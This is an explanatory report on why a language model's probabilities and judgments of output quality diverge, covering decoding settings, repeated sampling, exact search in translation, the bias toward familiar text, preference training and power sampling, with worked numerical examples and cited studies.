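# When a language model's likelihood and judgments of quality come apart

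## Probability, support and judgments of quality

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To answer a question, a program draws a continuation from those probabilities, one piece at a time. Training fits the probabilities to a large body of existing text, so they measure how typical a continuation would be of such text. Its quality depends on other things, such as whether code runs or an answer matches the key. In this report, the generator is the model that produces outputs, and the evaluator is whatever judges them. The generator's probabilities and the evaluator's judgments often rank the possible outputs differently.

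Each answer a model gives is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so a model can fail a question on its first try and solve it within a hundred. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each, and when it had 250 attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%. Current models show the same kind of gap on harder work. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine of them 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the model has to build on its own earlier code. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts but solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

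### How a model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a token v with logit zᵥ,

P(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

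where u runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a special token that ends the output. Models that work this way are autoregressive. The probability of a whole output y = (y₁, …, yₘ), given a prompt x, follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This product is the output's likelihood, and it shrinks fast as the output gets longer. If the most probable token at each of ten steps has a probability of 0.45, whatever tokens came before, the output made of those ten tokens has a likelihood of 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 2,900. No other ten-token output is more likely, but a random draw will almost never produce it.

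A high likelihood does not guarantee that a text is correct. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that no term in the training objective refers to the world. Training adjusts the model to predict its corpus well, so a high likelihood indicates that the text is typical of that corpus.

### From probabilities to an output

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats both as versions of one scheme, in which greedy decoding corresponds to a distribution that puts all its probability on a single token.

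Several settings change how the next token is sampled. Temperature (T) divides every logit by T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, often between 0.9 and 0.95. With four candidate tokens at 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 and a threshold of 0.95, it keeps the first three.

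Top-k and top-p both truncate the distribution to avoid drawing implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that such tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, an untruncated sampler is then almost certain to draw at least one, and the rest of the text has to continue from that mistake.

Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable text, the mode of the distribution, because it chooses each token without taking later tokens into account. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with an output of likelihood 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The mode starts with B and has likelihood 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search, which carries several partial outputs forward at once, would find the mode here with two beams.

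Lowering the temperature would make the mode less likely to be drawn in this example. At T = 0.5 the share of B falls from 0.4 to 0.31, so the mode comes up in at most 31% of draws instead of 36%. Zenn and Geiping (2026) show in *When are likely answers right?* that this happens because methods that rescale one token at a time favour outputs whose next token is likely, rather than outputs that are likely as a whole sequence.

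Users can no longer choose these settings for many leading models. Claude 5 Sonnet does not support temperature, top-k or top-p, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many firms' models. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p value, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for routing requests to models. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that developers compiled on OpenAI's forum, lists similar restrictions for OpenAI's reasoning models. Users of such models cannot request the greedy output, so it is safest to treat the first answer they get as one draw under the provider's settings.

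### Support needs a number of samples

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with non-zero probability. For a language model this set is nearly useless as it stands, because the exponential in the softmax is positive for any finite logit, which gives every token some probability at every step. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite output the generation rules permit therefore has some probability too. The support of even a very weak model includes a correct proof of a theorem, along with every failed proof. A text also usually has one standard division into tokens and many nonstandard ones, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax gives the nonstandard ones some probability as well, though typically a small one.

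Brown and colleagues conclude that any such model would solve every problem given unlimited samples. But when they tested eight models from the open Pythia family on a set of competitive-programming problems, taking 10,000 samples per problem from each model, none of the samples was correct.

A useful statement about support therefore names a number of samples. Let p be the success rate per attempt, the total probability of all correct outputs to one prompt. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct is then

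1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Wu and colleagues build on this to define empirical support as the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in n attempts. A question will rarely be in this set if p, the chance of a correct answer on each attempt, is far below 1/n. Allowing more attempts can greatly enlarge the set. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, one small reasoning model in their study was right 12% of the time with a single attempt, but solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each.

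A run of failures, however, doesn't show whether p is zero or just small. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted each of ten hard mathematics problems 132 times and failed every time. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, p is 1/1,024, and the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

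Decoding settings also change p. Temperature changes the probabilities but leaves every output possible, whereas truncation, as Zenn and Geiping note, changes the support. If every correct output has to pass through a token that top-p drops, p is exactly zero and no number of samples will produce one. So p depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings. It also depends on the evaluator, since a stricter or looser one would accept different outputs.

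### A divided answer and a rare one

Two invented distributions show how likelihood and correctness come apart in different ways.

In the DIVIDED case, the correct answer has ten wordings with a probability of 0.05 each. One wrong answer has a single wording with a probability of 0.20, and the remaining 0.30 is spread thinly over other wrong answers. The correct answer has half the total probability, so a single sample is right half the time, but the mode is wrong because the most probable wording belongs to a wrong answer. A vote returns the most frequent answer among many samples. If it groups wordings by meaning, 100 samples give the correct answer about 50 votes and the main wrong answer about 20. If it counts exact strings, each correct wording gets only about 5 votes, so the vote returns the same wrong answer as the mode.

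Whether greedy decoding gives a correct answer here depends on the first tokens. If all ten correct wordings open with the same token, and no other answer does, that token has probability 0.50 and greedy decoding follows it to a correct answer. If every wording opens with a token of its own, the wrong answer's token has the highest probability, 0.20, and greedy decoding picks it.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) already described this pattern in GPT-2 and GPT-3, early models from OpenAI. When asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above the rarer wording "U.S. of A.". *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a toy example in which the question is who barks. The probability of the correct answer is split between "dog" and "puppy", at 0.3 each,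 so "cat" wins with 0.4.

Competition of this kind cannot change a model's pick on a multiple-choice test if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023). With "dog" and "cat" as the options, the condition fails because "puppy" has a probability of 0.3 and the gap is 0.1. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer probably spread their probability over far more strings than in these examples, since thousands of different texts can end in the same answer.

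In the RARE case, all correct outputs together have a probability of 0.02. One wrong answer, always worded the same way, has a probability of 0.60, and other wrong answers share the remaining 0.38. The most probable output is therefore wrong, and a single sample has a 98% chance of being wrong. Voting also picks a wrong answer, however the votes are counted, and drawing more samples makes that result more likely. But the chance that 100 attempts include at least one correct output is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An evaluator that recognised correct outputs without error could raise the success rate from 2% to 87% by selecting from those 100 attempts, with no change to the generator.

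| | DIVIDED | RARE |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt (p) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Mode | wrong | wrong |
| Single sample | right half the time | right 1 time in 50 |
| Vote by meaning, many samples | right | wrong |
| Vote by exact wording, many samples | wrong | wrong |
| At least one correct in 100 samples | almost certain | about 87% |

In practice, low success rates occur on problems near the limit of what models can solve. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki reports that one of eleven independent attempts at a problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry reached the answer, a large exact integer.

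### What evaluators have to go on

Both cases assume an evaluator that can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Evaluators differ considerably in the evidence they use.

A proof checker, such as the one for the formal language Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows. It doesn't check whether the formal statement captures the question someone meant to ask. An answer key checks only the final answer, so it accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right result. Epoch AI can rely on an answer key for FrontierMath because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is unlikely to guess correctly.

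A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it checks the program's behaviour only on those inputs. It can accept a bad program or reject a good one. While hardening their own tests, Zeng and colleagues found that a program could fake a 194-fold speed-up of an encryption function by storing its outputs and returning them for repeated inputs. The reference solution's speed-up was 38-fold. They also cite a review of SWE-bench, the larger set behind SWE-bench Lite, in which annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. Some of the failures in the older SWE-bench figures may therefore have been valid fixes.

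A vote counts how often each answer occurs among the samples, without using any information about the problem. This count estimates the total probability the generator gives each answer, so a vote can repair DIVIDED but cannot help with RARE.

People can judge qualities that no program tests, such as whether an explanation is clear, but they can read only so many outputs. A learned evaluator is a trained model that judges outputs in their place. It takes the problem and a candidate output and returns a score. How useful it is depends on the model. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempt one command-line task 32 times. Only one attempt passed the task's tests, but when the same model judged the attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2, a stronger open model, judged the same attempts and identified the one that passed.

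## Why the most probable text is often not the best

Likelihood is not a reliable guide to quality. When machine translation researchers searched harder for the most probable text, the translations got worse. Their work distinguishes search errors, where the decoding method misses the most likely output, from model errors, where the model gives a bad output a higher likelihood than a good one. A better search removes search errors, but because of model errors, it also finds bad outputs that a weaker search would have missed.

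### Exact search in machine translation

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can score them all. Translation systems therefore relied on beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of partial translations at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to identify the model's most probable translation without scoring every one.

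Their method depends on the fact that every token has a probability below 1, so each added token lowers the likelihood of a partial translation. The program first runs beam search and keeps the likelihood of the result as a threshold. It then searches the possible translations depth-first, following one line of tokens to its end before going back to try another. When a partial translation falls below the threshold, the program abandons it and all its continuations, which can only be less likely. When a complete translation beats the threshold, its likelihood becomes the new threshold. Once no branches remain, the most likely translation found is the mode.

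Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English sentences, using a then-standard model to translate them into German. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

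For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search usually failed to find the most probable translation, which is partly why its translations were good. Even with 100 beams, it failed for 53.6% of sentences.

The empty translation has a high likelihood because a text's likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An empty translation has only one token, the one that ends the text. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.001 at the start of a translation, and that a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The good translation then has a likelihood of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, so the empty one is about 27 times as likely. The gap widens for longer sentences, and the most likely translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

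The same arithmetic explains why wider beams made translations worse. A narrow beam drops the empty translation at the first step because enough other opening tokens have a probability above 0.001. A wide beam can keep candidates that end too early. Their likelihood stops falling once they end, while the likelihood of longer candidates falls with every token. As Stahlberg and Byrne widened the beam, search errors became rarer, but the translations became too short and BLEU fell.

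Banning very short outputs did not solve the problem. When the search had to return a translation at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source. Dividing the log-likelihood by the output's length, a common remedy, brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search then scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for plain beam search. A larger and better-tuned model gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences, half as often as the standard model. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model, and the 2019 percentages do not apply to current systems.

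### A task with one right answer

In some tasks, the most probable output is nearly always sensible. Forster, Meister and Cotterell applied exact search to models that inflect words in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021). Given a dictionary form and a grammatical description, such as the German *Bruder* ("brother") and "genitive plural", these models spell out the inflected form, *Brüder*.

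Across 90 languages, the main model, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), never gave the empty string the highest probability. Greedy decoding missed the most probable output for only 0.68% of words. Exact search didn't lower accuracy, which was 90.37% against 90.34% for greedy decoding.

Forster and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The first is that inflection nearly always has one right answer, so a good model can put most of its probability on a single string. A sentence has many good translations that have to share the probability, as the ten correct wordings did in the DIVIDED case. The second is that a task with a larger range of outputs takes far more training examples to learn.

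Results for Zarma, a West African language with just 56 training examples, suggest that the amount of data matters even when the task is nearly one-to-one. With a second type of model, a hidden Markov model, the empty string was the most probable output for 81.25% of the Zarma test words. By this reasoning, the most probable output is safest when the answer is short and fixed and the model has seen many similar cases. Writing an essay or a long proof is closer to translation, because many different texts would be acceptable.

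### Typical text contains some surprises

The most probable text can be strange even when the model and the search are both flawless. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But nobody would expect to see it, because only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ have exactly 60. Around 97% of all runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

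The most probable sequence, 100 heads, is a poor example of what the coin does, even though the model of the coin and the search are both correct. Similarly, writers often choose a word that is not the most predictable one, so a long passage made only of the most predictable words would be as odd as 100 heads.

In information theory, the information content of an output is the negative logarithm of its likelihood, so a less likely output carries more information. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The run of 100 heads carries about 74 bits, and a run with 60 heads carries about 97. The average over all runs, called the entropy of the distribution, is also about 97 bits.

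*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes the expected information hypothesis, which is that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. If so, quality should rise with likelihood up to a point and then fall.

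The researchers tested the hypothesis on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, both early models. They generated the texts with several decoding methods, including greedy decoding, beam search and random sampling. Five people rated each text on scales from 0 to 7, judging the stories on fluency and naturalness. The researchers also estimated the model's entropy for each prompt by drawing 100 samples.

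The information content of the best-rated outputs and the human-written texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to carry much less information, meaning they were too probable. Texts with information content within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than those outside that range. The pattern also held per token, so text length alone does not explain it.

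These ratings are good evidence for only half of the hypothesis, that text can be too predictable. Nearly all the decoding methods favour likely text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts were much less probable than the entropy would suggest. Meister and colleagues rely mostly on earlier observations of incoherent text for the claim that text can also be too surprising. The hypothesis also concerns whether a text seems human, not whether a proof or a program is correct.

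### The pull towards familiar answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4, the leading model of that year, was much less accurate when the correct output was improbable text, even when a task had exactly one correct output. The researchers asked it to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Some messages were ordinary sentences from a news site. To make improbable ones, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length and then shuffled the order. The decoding steps are identical for both, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

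Bayes' rule explains the pull:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that output is in general. With a perfect decoder, the first factor would be zero for every output but one, so the second would have no influence. A trained network is never that certain, so the second factor has some influence.

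One test sentence, when decoded correctly, ended with "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own". Suppose the coded letters make "owl" 20 times as likely as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "their". Combining the two makes "own" 50 times as likely. The error would then be in the model's probabilities, and a better search would only return the wrong word more reliably. Repeated sampling would still produce "owl" about once in 51 attempts. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, so their 13% figure measures the model's first choice, not how often a correct decoding would appear among many samples.

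The bias toward probable text was stronger with ciphers that GPT-4 was worse at decoding. Given messages in rot-10, which is much rarer online, it sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

Models have a similar weakness in telling unusual events from impossible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), models less reliably gave a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one when the possible event was atypical. Their accuracy dropped further when the word that made the event impossible was related to the rest of the sentence.

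#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to check a likely-sounding first guess. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

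McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways a bias towards likely text could affect the model's answers. The model may drift towards such text while it writes its reasoning, or it may favour a line of reasoning because the answer it leads to looks plausible. The researchers could not tell which, because OpenAI did not show users the reasoning.

Later studies mostly take a well-known puzzle instead and change a detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often lost more than 60% of their score on the altered problems, and longer thinking did not seem to help. But some of these problems had no solution, so part of the loss may reflect a tendency to offer a solution even when none exists.

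*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a case in which extra reasoning did harm. The puzzle was a version of the rabbit-breeding problem that normally leads to the Fibonacci numbers, but with permanently infertile rabbits. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. The reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary and returned to the Fibonacci numbers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that all eleven leading models it covers similarly recalled memorised solutions that no longer fit.

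In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people answer riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

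The study also links the errors to memorisation. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and failed the altered version. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the results probably understate what they can do. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly.

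Altering a puzzle changes how familiar both the question and the answer are, so altered puzzles give only indirect evidence about answers. *The Shared Word* (2026) examines answers more directly, using Dutch puzzles in which several clues point to one word. Across the puzzles, the answer's frequency in ordinary Dutch correlated with accuracy at 0.45 for models, which included versions of GPT-5.6, and at 0.34 for people. Since common words were also easier for people, only part of the effect may be specific to language models.

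There is also evidence that a model in doubt doesn't simply name whatever is best known. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined models' choices between two named candidates. In the cases that its probe questions left undecided, models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the more famous candidate only 45% to 50% of the time. Hallucinations were also less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Fame is a crude measure of how likely a name is in a particular sentence, so these results don't contradict the cipher experiments, but they do mean that the popularity of the alternatives isn't enough to predict a model's errors.

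Better instructions can weaken a model's bias toward probable text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that include an automatically written strategy for the task. On shift ciphers, these prompts raised accuracy most for the uncommon shifts. Evidently, the models could already do more of the decoding than their answers to a plain prompt showed.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People rate or compare its outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a numerical reward, and training then raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier self. If P₀ is the distribution before this training, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

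P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The reward could in principle correct the pull towards familiar text. But raters like familiar text too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as the true usefulness u of an output plus a bonus for being typical:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log P₀(y | x)

Putting this into the first formula gives

P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x)^γ × exp(u(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

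If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and training exaggerates existing differences in likelihood. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but one was four times as likely as the other before training. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1. With a larger γ, the model would tell the more likely joke nearly every time.

*Verbalized Sampling* measured α on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher likelihood under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The measured α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with likelihoods from GLM 4.5.

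These numbers show a real preference, but they probably overstate the bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing may well be more typical, in which case some of the measured α would be a reward for quality. The study also measured likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the likelihood of the whole output, so the measured values of α do not translate directly into a value of γ.

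More ratings would not remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer includes their taste for conventional answers (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026).

The consequences could be serious for rare correct outputs. In the RARE case, the correct answer had a probability of 0.02 and the main wrong answer 0.60. Suppose the correct answer has a single wording, the other wrong answers have a probability of 0.01 each, and raters cannot tell right from wrong. With γ at 2, the correct answer's probability falls to about 0.001, and the chance of finding it in 100 attempts drops from 87% to about 10%. *PRISM* (2026) describes this problem in trained models, where repeated samples return the same few ideas and the rarer and stronger ones are harder to find.

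#### How narrow the outputs become

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to pick at random from a set of equally likely options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. In some cases the favourite's logit was more than 14 above those of its rivals, which means odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, the usual advice for getting more variety, can therefore fail, since doubling it from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

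Different models also tend to give the same answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranks 105 models by how unusual their one-word answers are. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the 14th most unusual, yet only 1% of its answers were unique to it.

Rater preference cannot explain all of this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and training on preferences reduced it, which fits the explanation. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Karouzos and colleagues, who found that some model families lose most of their diversity during training on examples, before any preference data is used. It also reports that some models' output is more varied than the data it should match. The examples can also be narrow. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man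 named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. Training with automatic checkers instead of raters can reduce diversity as well.

Narrow output is sometimes desirable. In Liu's study, the samples all meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Users should want this agreement on a factual question, provided the shared answer is right.

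Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without further training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. In creative writing, the outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request.

### Likelihood and reward after preference training

Preference training also changes how likelihood relates to quality, in a way that depends on whether one compares single texts or large sets of them. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the same formula for the trained distribution. In logarithms, it becomes

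log P(y | x) = log P₀(y | x) + r(x, y) / β + constant

In a large sample from the trained model, the average of the left side is almost fixed, for the same reason that nearly every long run of the coin has about 60% heads. The two averages on the right therefore add up to a nearly fixed total, so samples with a higher average reward are less likely under the original model. For example, if the total is −100, a sample with an average log-likelihood of −120 has an average scaled reward of 20, and a sample with an average log-likelihood of −130 has an average scaled reward of 30.

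The researchers checked this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had undergone preference training. They generated 2,000 texts under each of 25 combinations of temperature and truncation, and compared each text's reward with its likelihood under the model as it was before that training. The correlation was positive across individual texts (+0.38) but negative across sets of texts (−0.93), an instance of Simpson's paradox.

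The positive correlation means that more typical text tends to earn a somewhat higher reward, as one would expect if raters like familiar text. The negative correlation appears when a user changes the sampling temperature. At higher temperatures, this model's outputs were on average less likely under the original model and earned a higher reward.

The −0.93 figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Tan and colleagues computed it from 50,000 sets, but they made the sets by resampling texts from the 25 combinations, so the figure mostly reflects 25 distinct conditions. They also used the reward model that had guided the training as the judge, and a high score from that model does not guarantee that a person would prefer the text.

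## Sharpening a model's distribution towards likely outputs

Favouring likely outputs made translations and stories worse, but it can improve answers to mathematical problems. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.6% of them with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with a method that favours outputs with a high overall likelihood. The method involved no further training and no checking of the model's answers along the way.

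Sharpening a distribution means making its likely outputs even more likely. Karan and Du were interested in sharpening because of a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on its own attempts and a checker rewards the correct ones. Some researchers argue that this training mostly sharpens the model's original distribution. If they are right, sampling from a sharpened version of that distribution should give similar accuracy without further training.

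### The power distribution

One way to sharpen a distribution is to raise the likelihood of every complete output to a power α greater than 1, and then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

P_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Z, where Z = Σ P(y′ | x)^α over all possible outputs y′

This is the power distribution. It equals the model's own distribution at α = 1 and concentrates on the mode as α grows. The exponent γ that came from raters' preference for typical text has the same effect.

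Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, α = 1/T, but one token at a time. To compare the two methods, take the earlier example in which greedy decoding missed the mode. Suppose A (probability 0.6) has two possible continuations with probability 0.5 each, and B (probability 0.4) has two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| Output | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
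| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| B, likely continuation (the mode) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| B, unlikely continuation | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Unlike a lower temperature, the power distribution makes the mode more common. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the two differ by a single factor for each token. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token v is proportional to

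P(v)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ P(continuation | v)^α over all continuations of v

Low-temperature sampling leaves out ζ, which is large when a token leads to a few likely continuations and small when it leads to many unlikely ones. Here ζ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for B. Multiplying by ζ gives weights of 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.18 for A and 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.13 for B, so B's share is 42%, compared with 31% under low-temperature sampling.

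Karan and Du argue that this look-ahead suits reasoning, because a single token can determine whether a solution succeeds. A token may have a high probability only because many mediocre continuations begin with it.

### Sampling whole texts

A program cannot compute Z, because it would have to add up every possible output. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics, avoids the problem by only ever comparing two outputs, so that Z cancels. Karan and Du apply it as follows, with α = 4:

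1. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, sampling at temperature 0.25.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, keeps everything before that position and samples a new version of the rest.
3. It compares the new text y′ with the old text y and computes an acceptance probability, A = min(1, [P(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [P(y)^α × q(y′ | y)]). Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y.
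4. With probability A it keeps the new text. Otherwise it returns to the old one.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4 it adds another block, and it continues until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for the fact that step 2 proposes some texts more often than others. In the example with four outputs and α = 2, suppose each proposal is a fresh draw from the original model. The fraction in step 3 then simplifies to P(y′) / P(y). The program always accepts a move from an output with likelihood 0.30 to one with 0.36, accepts the reverse move 83% of the time, and accepts a move from 0.36 to 0.04 only 11% of the time. Over many rounds, the outputs would appear in the proportions of the power distribution, but ten rounds per block only approximate those proportions.

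Because of the resampling, the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of 679 tokens, the average length on MATH500. The total number of tokens it generates grows with the square of the answer's length.

Karan and Du compared their sampler with versions of the same models that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using a standard algorithm named GRPO. Besides MATH500, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks with tests, and GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

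| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, which its training had not covered. But most of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature, which needs no special sampler. On MATH500, this accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points, and looking ahead to whole texts adds the other 5.8.

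The programming results are less secure. With Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, power sampling scored 73.2% on HumanEval and the reinforcement-learning version only 13.4%. The model scored 21.3% without reinforcement learning, so that training had evidently made it worse at programming, and outscoring the trained version means little. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, later ran the same model on HumanEval and obtained 51.8% at temperature 1. Power sampling with Metropolis–Hastings scored 62.8%, below the 65.9% for low temperature, so the ranking of the methods changed between the two tests.

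### Faster samplers

Several groups tried in 2026 to reduce the computation that power sampling needs. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor ζ directly. They take the few most probable next tokens, generate several continuations from each, and use the continuations' likelihoods to adjust the tokens' probabilities. They report a delay more than ten times shorter than with Metropolis–Hastings.

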